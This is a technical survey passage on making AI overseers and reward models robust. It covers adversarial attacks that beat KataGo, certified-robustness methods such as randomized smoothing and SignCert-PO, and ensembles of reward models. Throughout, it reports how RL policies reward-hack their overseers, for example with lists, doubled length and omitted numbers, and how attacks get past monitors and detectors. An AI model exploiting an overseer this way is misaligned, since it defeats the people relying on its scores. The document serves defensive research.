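The FAR AI-led study *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tried to harden KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, against adversarial attacks. Researchers had earlier trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games, using queries to KataGo's network but no access to its weights or gradients. Amateurs can beat this adversary, but it defeats KataGo by luring the program into forming a ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then capturing the ring, which KataGo wrongly treats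 as safe. People can easily learn to avoid this "cyclic" attack.

KataGo's developer had already responded by starting a small share of its training games from hand-made positions containing such rings. The version from December 2023 no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then continued training a later version of the adversary against it, and won 65% of games with a slightly different ring, even though KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and needs only a few dozen for superhuman play. They also found an unrelated exploit, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, that won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training data. A new adversary with a larger ring still beat the version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

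The researchers next automated the process. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that round's adversary. But the final adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as KataGo, won 42% of games against the final KataGo when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary, trained separately without seeing the intermediate versions, used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo and won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Both adversaries still used cyclic attacks. The variants look much the same to people, and the same defense works against all of them, but KataGo had to learn to counter each one separately.

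Patching did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original attack had easily beaten the unpatched program at that level. Changing the network's design gave no better protection. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, and an adversary given further training beat it in 78% of games.

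The middle rounds show that a failed attack isn't a reliable sign that training can stop. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did poorly against the KataGo version it was meant to beat, which made those versions look robust. But the final adversary beat all of them, and the researchers conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Adv-RM stops when its own attack stops working, and that attack could fail for the same reason. An attack trained separately from a different starting point would be a better test.

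Those who see robustness as a matter of sample efficiency could object that the final tests froze KataGo and gave the attacker time to work, whereas an overseer that developers keep updating only has to resist attack until the next update. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that adapt during an attack. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

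In RLHF, however, training the policy also produces the attack, and the attacker uses more computation than the reward model. The Go adversaries succeeded with 5% to 26% of their victim's computation. In the runs that Bukharin and colleagues describe, the policy and the reward model start from the same language model, and training the policy takes six times as many GPU-hours as training the reward model.

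## What can be certified about an overseer

After adversarial training, a stronger search may still find exploits that earlier searches missed, as happened with KataGo. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a certain kind exists, so no search can find one. It usually gives a certified radius, which is a distance around an input within which no change can alter the model's decision.

Researchers developed certificates mainly for image classifiers. Their usefulness for an overseer depends on how much compute they require for a language model and on exactly what they prove.

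### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used method is randomized smoothing, which needs no access to the model's internals. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects an answer that the model represents internally as a list of numbers, x. The smoothed judge adds random noise to many copies of x, runs the original judge on each copy and returns the more common verdict. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard radius, a distance within which changes to x cannot change the smoothed judge's verdict.

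The noise added to each number is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the original judge gives the winning verdict on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed judge gives the same verdict on every input closer to x than

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

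The proof looks for the worst judge that would still produce the observed p. Suppose the winning verdict is "reject" and an attacker moves x by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so some copies become less likely and others more likely. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe the next step as packing a knapsack. The worst judge rejects the copies that the move makes rarest, then the next rarest, until the rejected copies had a total probability of p before the move. With normal noise, these copies fill one side of a flat boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The move brings the center of the cloud closer to that boundary by d, so the probability of rejection is now

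p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the verdict can flip. Any other judge with the same p loses less.

The same argument works for a score between 0 and 1, and it also limits how far the score can rise, which is the direction that matters for an overseer. If a bad answer has an average score of s over its noisy copies, a move of d can raise that average to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + d/σ). With s = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, no move of 0.25 or less can raise it above 0.37.

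The randomized defenses described earlier often just obstructed the attacker's search. Randomized smoothing allows a proof because the distribution of the noise is known. The guarantee covers only the smoothed judge, so training has to use that judge instead of the original.

The method takes a lot of computation because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. It has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. According to Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, the usual practice is to run the model 100,000 times per input and accept a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. The number of samples also caps the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same verdict, the data support a p of only 0.99993 and a radius of 3.8σ. With 100 copies, the cap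 is 1.5σ. Voráček's improved procedure stops sampling once the outcome is clear, which can happen after very few runs if an input obviously can't be certified.

Tamber and colleagues scored roughly 330,000 answers in each policy training run. Certifying every score from one run in the usual way would require running the reward model 33 billion times. Using smoothed scores without certifying them takes far fewer samples, but still requires running the reward model multiple times per answer.

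*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that randomized smoothing applies to classification, not to generated text. The paper therefore adds a classifier that sorts the model's outputs into categories, and certifies the category. A judge that reasons in writing already fits this scheme if only its final verdict counts.

### Bounds computed from the network itself

Interval bound propagation gives a guarantee without sampling. It starts with a range for every input number and computes a range for every number in each later layer. If a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a − b lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the range for an answer's score is entirely below the acceptance threshold, no input within the starting ranges can pass.

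The method's weakness is that it treats the numbers as independent. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the rule for subtraction puts a − a between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero. These overestimates build up from layer to layer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that developers have to train the network specially to keep the ranges tight, and that the approach takes too much time and memory to be feasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. A tighter variant, convex relaxation, has the same problem.

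Another approach limits how quickly the whole network's score can change as its input changes. A score is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than L·d. If L = 10 and a chosen answer outscores a rejected one by 0.8, an attacker who alters only the rejected answer has to move it by at least 0.08 to reverse the ranking. Cullen and colleagues note that such certificates can be ten times faster to compute than those from randomized smoothing, but often have smaller radii and work with fewer architectures.

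The usual way to bound L is to multiply the bounds of the individual layers, and the product grows quickly with depth. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost when the product is kept small throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, while an ordinary model reached 39.4%. To match the ordinary model, the bound had to rise to 10^264. At that bound, the margin of 0.8 guarantees a radius of only 8 × 10^−265, which gives no protection. The true slope may be far lower than the bound, but that remains unproven. Many reward models are also more than ten times as large as this transformer.

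Measuring slopes is much easier than proving a limit on them. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) measured the ratio of the change in reward to the distance between the internal representations of images, using images that an untuned generator produced as it removed noise. For the aesthetic score, the largest ratio was 0.0025, and 99% were below 0.001.

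Ratios of score change to distance, measured between ordinary images, can miss the steepest slope at any one of them, which an optimizer would exploit. The toy overseer with fine ripples had slopes of up to 10 in each output number, but a single ripple changes the score by at most 0.02 between any two points. Two outputs that differ by 1 in a single number would therefore give a ratio of 0.02 or less.

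### Counting changed tokens

A radius in the space of token vectors is hard to interpret for text. If swapping a token moves its vector by a distance of 1, a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover even one swap. Certificates for text therefore usually count changed tokens. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance between two texts of the same length as the number of positions where their tokens differ.

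The noise has to change as well. One option is to replace every token with a blank with probability β, independently of the others. Suppose an attacker changes d tokens. If the noise happens to blank out all of them, which has a probability of β^d, the original and altered texts look identical to the model. In the worst case the attacker gains everything in all other cases, so

p′ ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

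The guarantee shrinks quickly as more tokens change. With β = 0.1 and a detector that is right on every noisy copy (p = 1), the lower bound on p′ is 0.1 after one changed token, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. A majority verdict needs p′ above 0.5, so this bound can't certify the verdict against even one change.

Chen and colleagues get around this with a very low threshold. They certify language models instructed to detect harmful requests. The smoothed detector flags a prompt if its average score over noisy copies exceeds 0.000046, so about one harmful verdict in 22,000 copies is enough. They chose this threshold by testing it on harmless prompts, but don't present that test as an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

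The experiments used 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and a million noisy copies of each. With noise that replaces tokens at random instead of blanking them, a GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. For three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average ranged from 1.02 to 1.86 tokens. In a sample of six configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero.

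In a more restricted setting, Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens of each request free of noise, added padding after the request, and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after those ten tokens. A Llama-3-8B detector then reached an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens. This radius counts only substitutions after the first ten tokens. None of these certificates covers insertions or deletions.

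The numbers are so small because the formula limits them. With a million samples and the 99% confidence level that Chen and colleagues used, the highest p the data can support is 0.9999954. For blanking noise with β = 0.1, this allows a radius of at most 4 tokens, whatever the text or the model. With β = 0.25, the maximum is 7. The Llama-3-8B detector averaged 6.57 with this noise in the restricted setting, so a better detector could improve on that only slightly.

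The meaning of a request also limits how large a detector's certified radius should be, because changing enough tokens makes a harmful request harmless, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated this limit at about 2.12 tokens on average, and the GPT-4o certificate almost reaches it. When they repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certificate for the Llama-3-8B detector with β = 0.25 rose only to 6.62. They attribute most of the gap to noise that alters important and unimportant words alike.

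The proven figures are far below those measured by attacks. Chen and colleagues also attacked chat models protected by the two kinds of noise, using white-box access and 20 added tokens. The protected models still refused 80% to 88% of the harmful requests, while most of the defenses without randomness dropped to zero. The researchers expect the true robustness to be low, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, and they think the randomness kept their attack from finding the failures. The comparison is loose, because the attacks measured a chat model's refusals and the certificates cover a detector's verdicts. Even so, a developer who relied on the attacks alone would probably overestimate the protection.

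Wang and colleagues keep an ordinary majority threshold, but this requires heavier noise. Their method keeps s of the n tokens and replaces the rest with similar words. The probability that d changed tokens all fall among the replaced ones is C(n − d, s)/C(n, s), where C counts the ways to choose s tokens. If the method keeps 5 of 20 tokens, the classifier sees texts in which three quarters of the words are substitutes, and the probability is 0.75 for one change and 0.55 for two. With two classes and p = 0.9, the guarantee under the most cautious assumption is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 after one change and 0.45, below a majority, after two, so the certified radius is one token.

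Wang and colleagues save computation by having a language model select the most informative tokens and then certifying the shortened text. This weakens the guarantee for the original text, because changing one word could alter which tokens the model selects.

### Constant verdicts and correct verdicts

A certificate with a radius of 6 covers changes to about 1% of a 500-token answer, but a policy can rewrite the whole answer. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a process reward model gave its maximum score to a single harmless sentence. A certificate around each flawed solution, even with a large radius, would not have covered that sentence.

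Developers could deal with the distance by certifying the score of every output the policy writes. The more basic problem, which Cullen and colleagues stress, is that a certificate guarantees that a verdict is constant but not that it is correct. If the judge wrongly accepts an answer, the certificate proves that it also accepts the answers nearby. They give the example of a classifier that has learned nothing and returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Randomized smoothing certifies every one of its verdicts with a radius of 0.67σ.

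Chen and colleagues' results include a real case of this kind. When they raised β to 1 in the restricted setting, the noise replaced every token after the first ten. The certified radius became infinite, but the detector could no longer distinguish between texts that began with the same ten tokens.

A large certified radius can be harmful in an overseer. If a judge accepts a bad answer and everything within six tokens of it, a policy that samples at random is much more likely to hit that region than to hit a single isolated text. The correct verdict can also change within a very short distance, because changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. If a judge correctly accepts the solution and has a certified radius of one token around it, the judge provably accepts the wrong version too.

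According to Cullen and colleagues, certificates can also help an attacker because they reveal where adversarial examples cannot be. A policy trained on scores gets this information only if developers make the certificate part of the reward. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information. A developer could apply this to training by sending uncertified verdicts to a person or a stronger judge. This would catch unstable mistakes but not those stable enough to be certified.

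### What a bounded slope buys and what it costs

A limit on the slope holds for every text, and it removes one kind of exploit, in which a tiny change to the output produces a large gain in score. An optimizer gained 10 points from the toy overseer with fine ripples by moving 1,000 output numbers by 0.0016 each, a total distance of √1000 × 0.0016, or about 0.05. If the overseer had a proven slope limit L of 10, the same move could have gained at most 0.5 points. For image generators, where an optimizer can follow the gradient to such exploits, this limit would provide substantial protection.

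The same slope limit of 10 does not rule out broad errors. The earlier toy overseer that overrated padding led the optimizer from a true quality of 9 down to 6, yet the steepest slope along that path was only √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5. Most of the exploits that policies have found in text, such as empty openers and invented refusals, look more like this error than like the ripples.

Lowering the slope limit L further also flattens the differences the policy should learn from. If all the outputs the policy is likely to produce lie within a distance D of each other, their scores differ by at most L·D, and the variance of the scores is at most (L·D)²/4. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If a slope limit divides all the scores by 10, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and this minimum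 time rises by a factor of about 4.6. The proof shows that both the gradient and its rate of change are small when the variance is low, so training that starts slowly can't speed up soon after.

Trainers can restore the variance by multiplying the scores by 10, which also restores the original slope. GRPO does something similar automatically when it divides by the standard deviation. A limit on the slope therefore helps only if it flattens the overseer's errors more than the real differences in quality, and the limit doesn't distinguish between them.

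Razin and colleagues tested the effect of low reward variance on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true reward without changing its rankings. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's outputs |
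|---|---|---|
| Proxy, trained only on the starting policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy, trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the six reward models (the five proxies and the compressed reward), the improvement in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. Six reward models is a small sample, and one of them was built to be accurate and slow, which partly explains the negative correlation.

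Accuracy still matters despite these results. When training against a proxy went on long enough, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, but not the largest rise in true reward. Variance also depends on the policy, so a limit on the slope that leaves enough contrast for one policy may leave too little for another.

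### Certifying the training update

No one appears to have published a certificate for the inputs of a reward model. The nearest work is by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), who instead certify the direction in which a score pushes the policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they ask how much the reward model itself would have to change before training pushed the other way. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to answers for which a small change would reverse the direction.

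It builds on a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each answer's advantage A is its score minus the average score for the group of answers to the same prompt. A wrong score does the most damage when it gives A the wrong sign, because training then reinforces an answer it should suppress.

The reward model's last layer computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the model's internal representation of the answer. Write h̄ for the average of h over the group. The constant b cancels, which leaves

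A = w·(h − h̄).

Now change the weights of the last layer from w to w + δ. The advantage changes by δ·(h − h̄). Among all changes of length ε, the most damaging one points directly against the current sign and shifts the advantage by ε‖h − h̄‖ towards zero. The sign is therefore safe as long as ε is smaller than

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst case for a given ε, which is the same as multiplying the advantage by the weight 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose an answer has A = 0.3 and its representation lies at a distance of 2 from the group's average. Then Δ = 0.3/2 = 0.15, and for ε = 0.05 the weight is 0.67, so training uses an advantage of 0.2. If the distance were 10, Δ would be 0.03 and the weight −0.67. SignCert-PO doesn't cut negative weights off at zero, so training would make this answer less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

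This is the randomized smoothing radius in a case simple enough to calculate without sampling. Adding normal noise with σ = 0.1 to the weights w leaves the sign in the first example unchanged with probability Φ(0.3/(0.1 × 2)) = Φ(1.5), or 93%. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) then gives 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 again. The calculation uses only numbers the reward model has already produced, and a training step took 7.47 seconds with it and 7.54 without it.

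The proof covers only the sign of one answer's advantage within one group, and only changes to the last layer. If the rest of the reward model can change too, a smaller change may flip the sign. Under a linear approximation, the length of the full gradient replaces the distance in the denominator. If the other weights contributed a gradient of length 4 in the example, the denominator would be √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5, and the radius would shrink from 0.15 to 0.07. Ono and colleagues found that the last-layer radius still ranks answers usefully under random noise, which is a milder test than the worst case. Its rank correlation with how often the sign stayed the same was 0.72 for noise in all the weights and 0.67 for noise in the input.

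The proof also doesn't connect ε to the reward model's actual error. If people's true preferences correspond to quite different weights, or depend on something that h doesn't represent, a wrong sign can have a large radius. The researchers don't estimate the reward model's error either. They set ε so that a fixed share of the answers in each batch has a radius below it, and choose that share by comparing win rates according to the gold model. For the smallest policy, the best setting gave 40% of the answers a negative weight. Developers without a gold model would have to choose the share some other way.

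The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and general instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table shows how often the gold model rated the trained policy's output above a reference answer. BSPO keeps the policy close to outputs that the starting policy would plausibly produce, and AdvPO penalizes scores that have little support in the reward model's training data. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of both because they found no public code.

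| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
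| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, TL;DR with Qwen 1.5B, it did clearly worse than BSPO and no better than ordinary training. Its lead on TL;DR with Qwen 3B was smaller than the variation between runs.

The largest gain, from 21.0% to 60.0% with Pythia 1B, comes mostly from avoiding a collapse. Ordinary training peaked at 55.8% before declining, so a developer who stopped it at the right moment would have lost only about four points. Adv-RM's main benefit also came from preventing a collapse. Other judges also favored SignCert-PO over ordinary training, but by different margins. Gemma-3-27B, which is unrelated to the models in the experiment, preferred SignCert-PO's summaries to the human-written ones in 43.7% of cases, compared with 13.3% for ordinary training.

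During those runs, the reward model correctly ranked an average of 52.9% of pairs of the policy's own outputs under ordinary training, hardly better than chance, and 62.8% under SignCert-PO with the best setting. SignCert-PO steers the policy towards outputs on which the reward model is more often right, without changing the reward model itself.

Ono and colleagues expected exploits to have representations far from the group's average, even when they score well. In a toy example with eight possible answers, the two exploits had the highest advantages and among the smallest radii. The language model experiments support this explanation less. The distance of the representation from the average differed little between answers with high and low weights, while the size of the advantage differed a lot. Weighting answers by the size of the advantage alone already gave Pythia 1B a 54.3% win rate.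 About 85% of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from giving less weight to answers that score close to the group's average, which doesn't require a representation of the answer. An exploit that scores far above the average would keep nearly its full weight under that rule.

More preference data didn't reliably improve SignCert-PO. With five or ten comparisons per prompt instead of one, its best setting still beat ordinary training. With twenty, ordinary training reached 64.1% in a single run, while SignCert-PO's six settings reached between 43.0% and 56.1%, even though the reward model was more accurate on the policy's outputs in all six. The researchers think the reward model had overfitted its data at twenty comparisons per prompt.

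All these runs also included a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced its strength to 0.001, a tenth of the value in the main Pythia 1B runs, the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

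## Ensembles of overseers and the errors they share

An exploit that fools one overseer may not fool another that learned to score differently. Developers can therefore have an ensemble of overseers score every output and combine the scores into a single reward, so that the policy gains less from an output that only one member overrates. An ensemble doesn't require a proof or a search for exploits, but it can only protect against errors that its members don't share.

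### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose k overseers give an output the scores r_1, …, r_k, with mean r̄ and standard deviation s. The usual rules for the combined reward R are

mean: R = r̄

minimum: R = min_i r_i

penalized mean: R = r̄ − λs,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some researchers subtract a multiple of the variance s² instead.

Under each rule, an optimizer with white-box access receives a weighted sum of the members' gradients, Σ w_i ∇r_i. For the mean, every weight is 1/k. For the minimum, the lowest-scoring member has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. Differentiating the penalized mean gives

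w_i = (1/k) · [1 − λ(r_i − r̄)/s].

Suppose five members score an output 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, and the last score is a mistake. With λ = 1, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | Combined reward | Weight on the mistaken member's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0 |
| Penalized mean | 0.59 | −0.19 |

The penalized mean rewards the optimizer for lowering the mistaken score. The minimum does not depend on that score, and the plain mean still rises by a fifth of any increase in it.

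The weights add up to 1 under all three rules, so any component shared by all the members' gradients reaches the optimizer without being reduced. If an exploit raises all five scores by 2 points, the reward also rises by 2 points under every rule.

Averaging also removes only part of the fine-grained errors that white-box access exposes. With the toy overseer that had 1,000 tiny ripples, an optimizer could gain 10 points from an unnoticeable change. If five overseers have ripples of the same size at random offsets, it can still gain about 4 points from their mean. Taking the minimum makes the gradient jump whenever a different member becomes the lowest, but an optimizer with the members' weights can smooth the minimum, as it can with a minimum over reasoning steps.

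The minimum and the penalty work only if the members' scores are on the same scale. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this, because it ignores any constant added to all the scores for a prompt. If one member's scores are 3 points lower than the others', that member will usually supply the minimum, and the ensemble will act like a single reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

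### The limit set by shared error

Let each score be the true quality plus an error, r_i = q + e_i. Suppose every error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the mean score, ē, then combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

Var(ē) = (1/k²) · [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.3 and k = 5, the variance is 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.66. Adding more members cannot bring the standard deviation below √0.3, or about 0.55.

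Choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs magnifies the remaining error. Let v be the variance of the combined error, and suppose that the errors are normally distributed. For any t > 0, the exponential of t times the largest of n errors is at most the sum of all n exponentials, and that sum averages n·exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[largest error] ≤ (ln n)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n / v), where it equals √(2v ln n). For n = 1,000, this is 3.72 times the standard deviation. The table shows the bound for ensembles of different sizes with σ = 1.

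| Members | Standard deviation of the mean's error, ρ = 0.3 | Bound on the largest of 1,000 errors, ρ = 0.3 | Same bound, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 2.47 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.15 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0.55 | 2.04 | 0 |

Quality also affects the score, so the output with the highest score is usually not the one with the largest error. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and independent of the errors, the best of 1,000 outputs has an average quality of 3.24. The average is 2.29 when a single overseer picks the output, 2.70 when an ensemble of five does, and 2.84 when the ensemble has an unlimited number of members. Five members therefore provide about three quarters of the improvement over a single overseer that is possible with this correlation.

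Like the random noise discussed earlier, errors of this kind reduce the improvement from selection but never make quality worse. The formula describes an ensemble on one distribution of outputs, and both σ and ρ may grow as the policy moves away from the training data.

### Members that differ only in fine-tuning

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported the first experiments with this defense for language models, and the results made it look close to a complete solution. The researchers trained five reward models from the same pretrained model and on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label the training pairs, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

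The first experiments used best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. Selecting by the ensemble's minimum score or variance-penalized mean showed no overoptimization, but selecting by the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

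Overoptimization was harder to prevent when training with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing variance among its members reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. Training with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

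With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had evidently led the policy towards outputs that some members overrated. An ensemble of four worked about as well as one of five, and both worked noticeably better than one of three.

These experiments did not test biases that human annotators share. A reward model produced the labels, and the artificial noise flipped them at random. Real annotators may consistently favor long or confident answers, and every ensemble member would then learn the same preference from the data.

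### Why different pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied the ensemble members more. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and determined which part of the same text corpus they saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

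On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when they were used to select outputs. Two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. When one model chose the best of several outputs, others with the same pretraining also rated that output too highly, while those with different pretraining rated it much lower.

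A plausible reason is that fine-tuning on a limited set of comparisons mostly changes how a model uses features it learned in pretraining. If those features make it hard to separate length from quality, each reward model built on them will tend to confuse the two in a similar way. A separate pretraining run produces somewhat different features, which reduces ρ. In the formula above, lowering ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 with five members cuts the variance from 0.44 to 0.36. Reaching 0.36 with ρ at 0.3 would take 12 members.

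The benefit was modest. For Reddit summaries, a larger reward model rated the outputs selected by 3-billion-parameter reward models higher than the starting policy's outputs in 90% of cases for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for single reward models. The choice of combination rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

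During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and least with ensembles whose members didn't. But the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble's members. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data.

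They also identified five exploits that worked on whole ensembles, even with different pretraining:

- Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- Policies trained to write factually consistent news summaries made them much shorter.
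- The same policies left out numbers, which removed a possible source of factual errors.

The members had all learned to associate these features with high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

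A linear example shows why a penalty on disagreement may not help. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra paragraph, and extra paragraphs are worthless. Ten extra paragraphs raise the mean by 10 points but the standard deviation by only 1.4. With λ = 1, the policy still gains 8.6 points, and the penalty cancels the gain only if λ is above 7. A penalty that strong would also punish many good outputs on which the models differ slightly.

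*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) analyzes the same problem in ensembles that estimate the value of an agent's actions. If the members' gradients point in nearly the same direction, there is some direction in which the members give similar estimates for unfamiliar actions, so the ensemble barely penalizes those actions. Its remedy is to train the members so that their gradients are less alike. For an overseer, this could make the members disagree about extra paragraphs, but it could also weaken their agreement on real quality, because that agreement also makes their gradients similar.

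### How many independent judges a panel contains

Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. Depending on the task and prompt, the average correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.46, higher than the 0.3 in the example above.

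Dividing σ² by the variance of the mean error gives the number of independent judges that would be equally reliable:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

On the main dataset, the correlation ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to about 2.0, and however many judges were added at this correlation, the equivalent would stay below 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

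The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets and a set of answer pairs like those used to test reward models, the best judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Developers need correct answers to identify the best judge, so a panel may still be the safer choice when they have none.

Errors by pairs of judges from the same developer had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than errors by pairs from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs all combined different developers. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the judges' errors also had a correlation of 0.44 on the answer pairs,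 where the correct choices were fixed.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this correlation to selection among many outputs. They assume that a prompt's outputs come from a known distribution, that apart from a constant for the prompt the errors average zero, and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. They prove that the score of the highest-scoring of n outputs overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, plus the constant. The chosen output's quality falls short of the best output's by at most twice the square-root term, because the chosen output may be overrated and the best one underrated.

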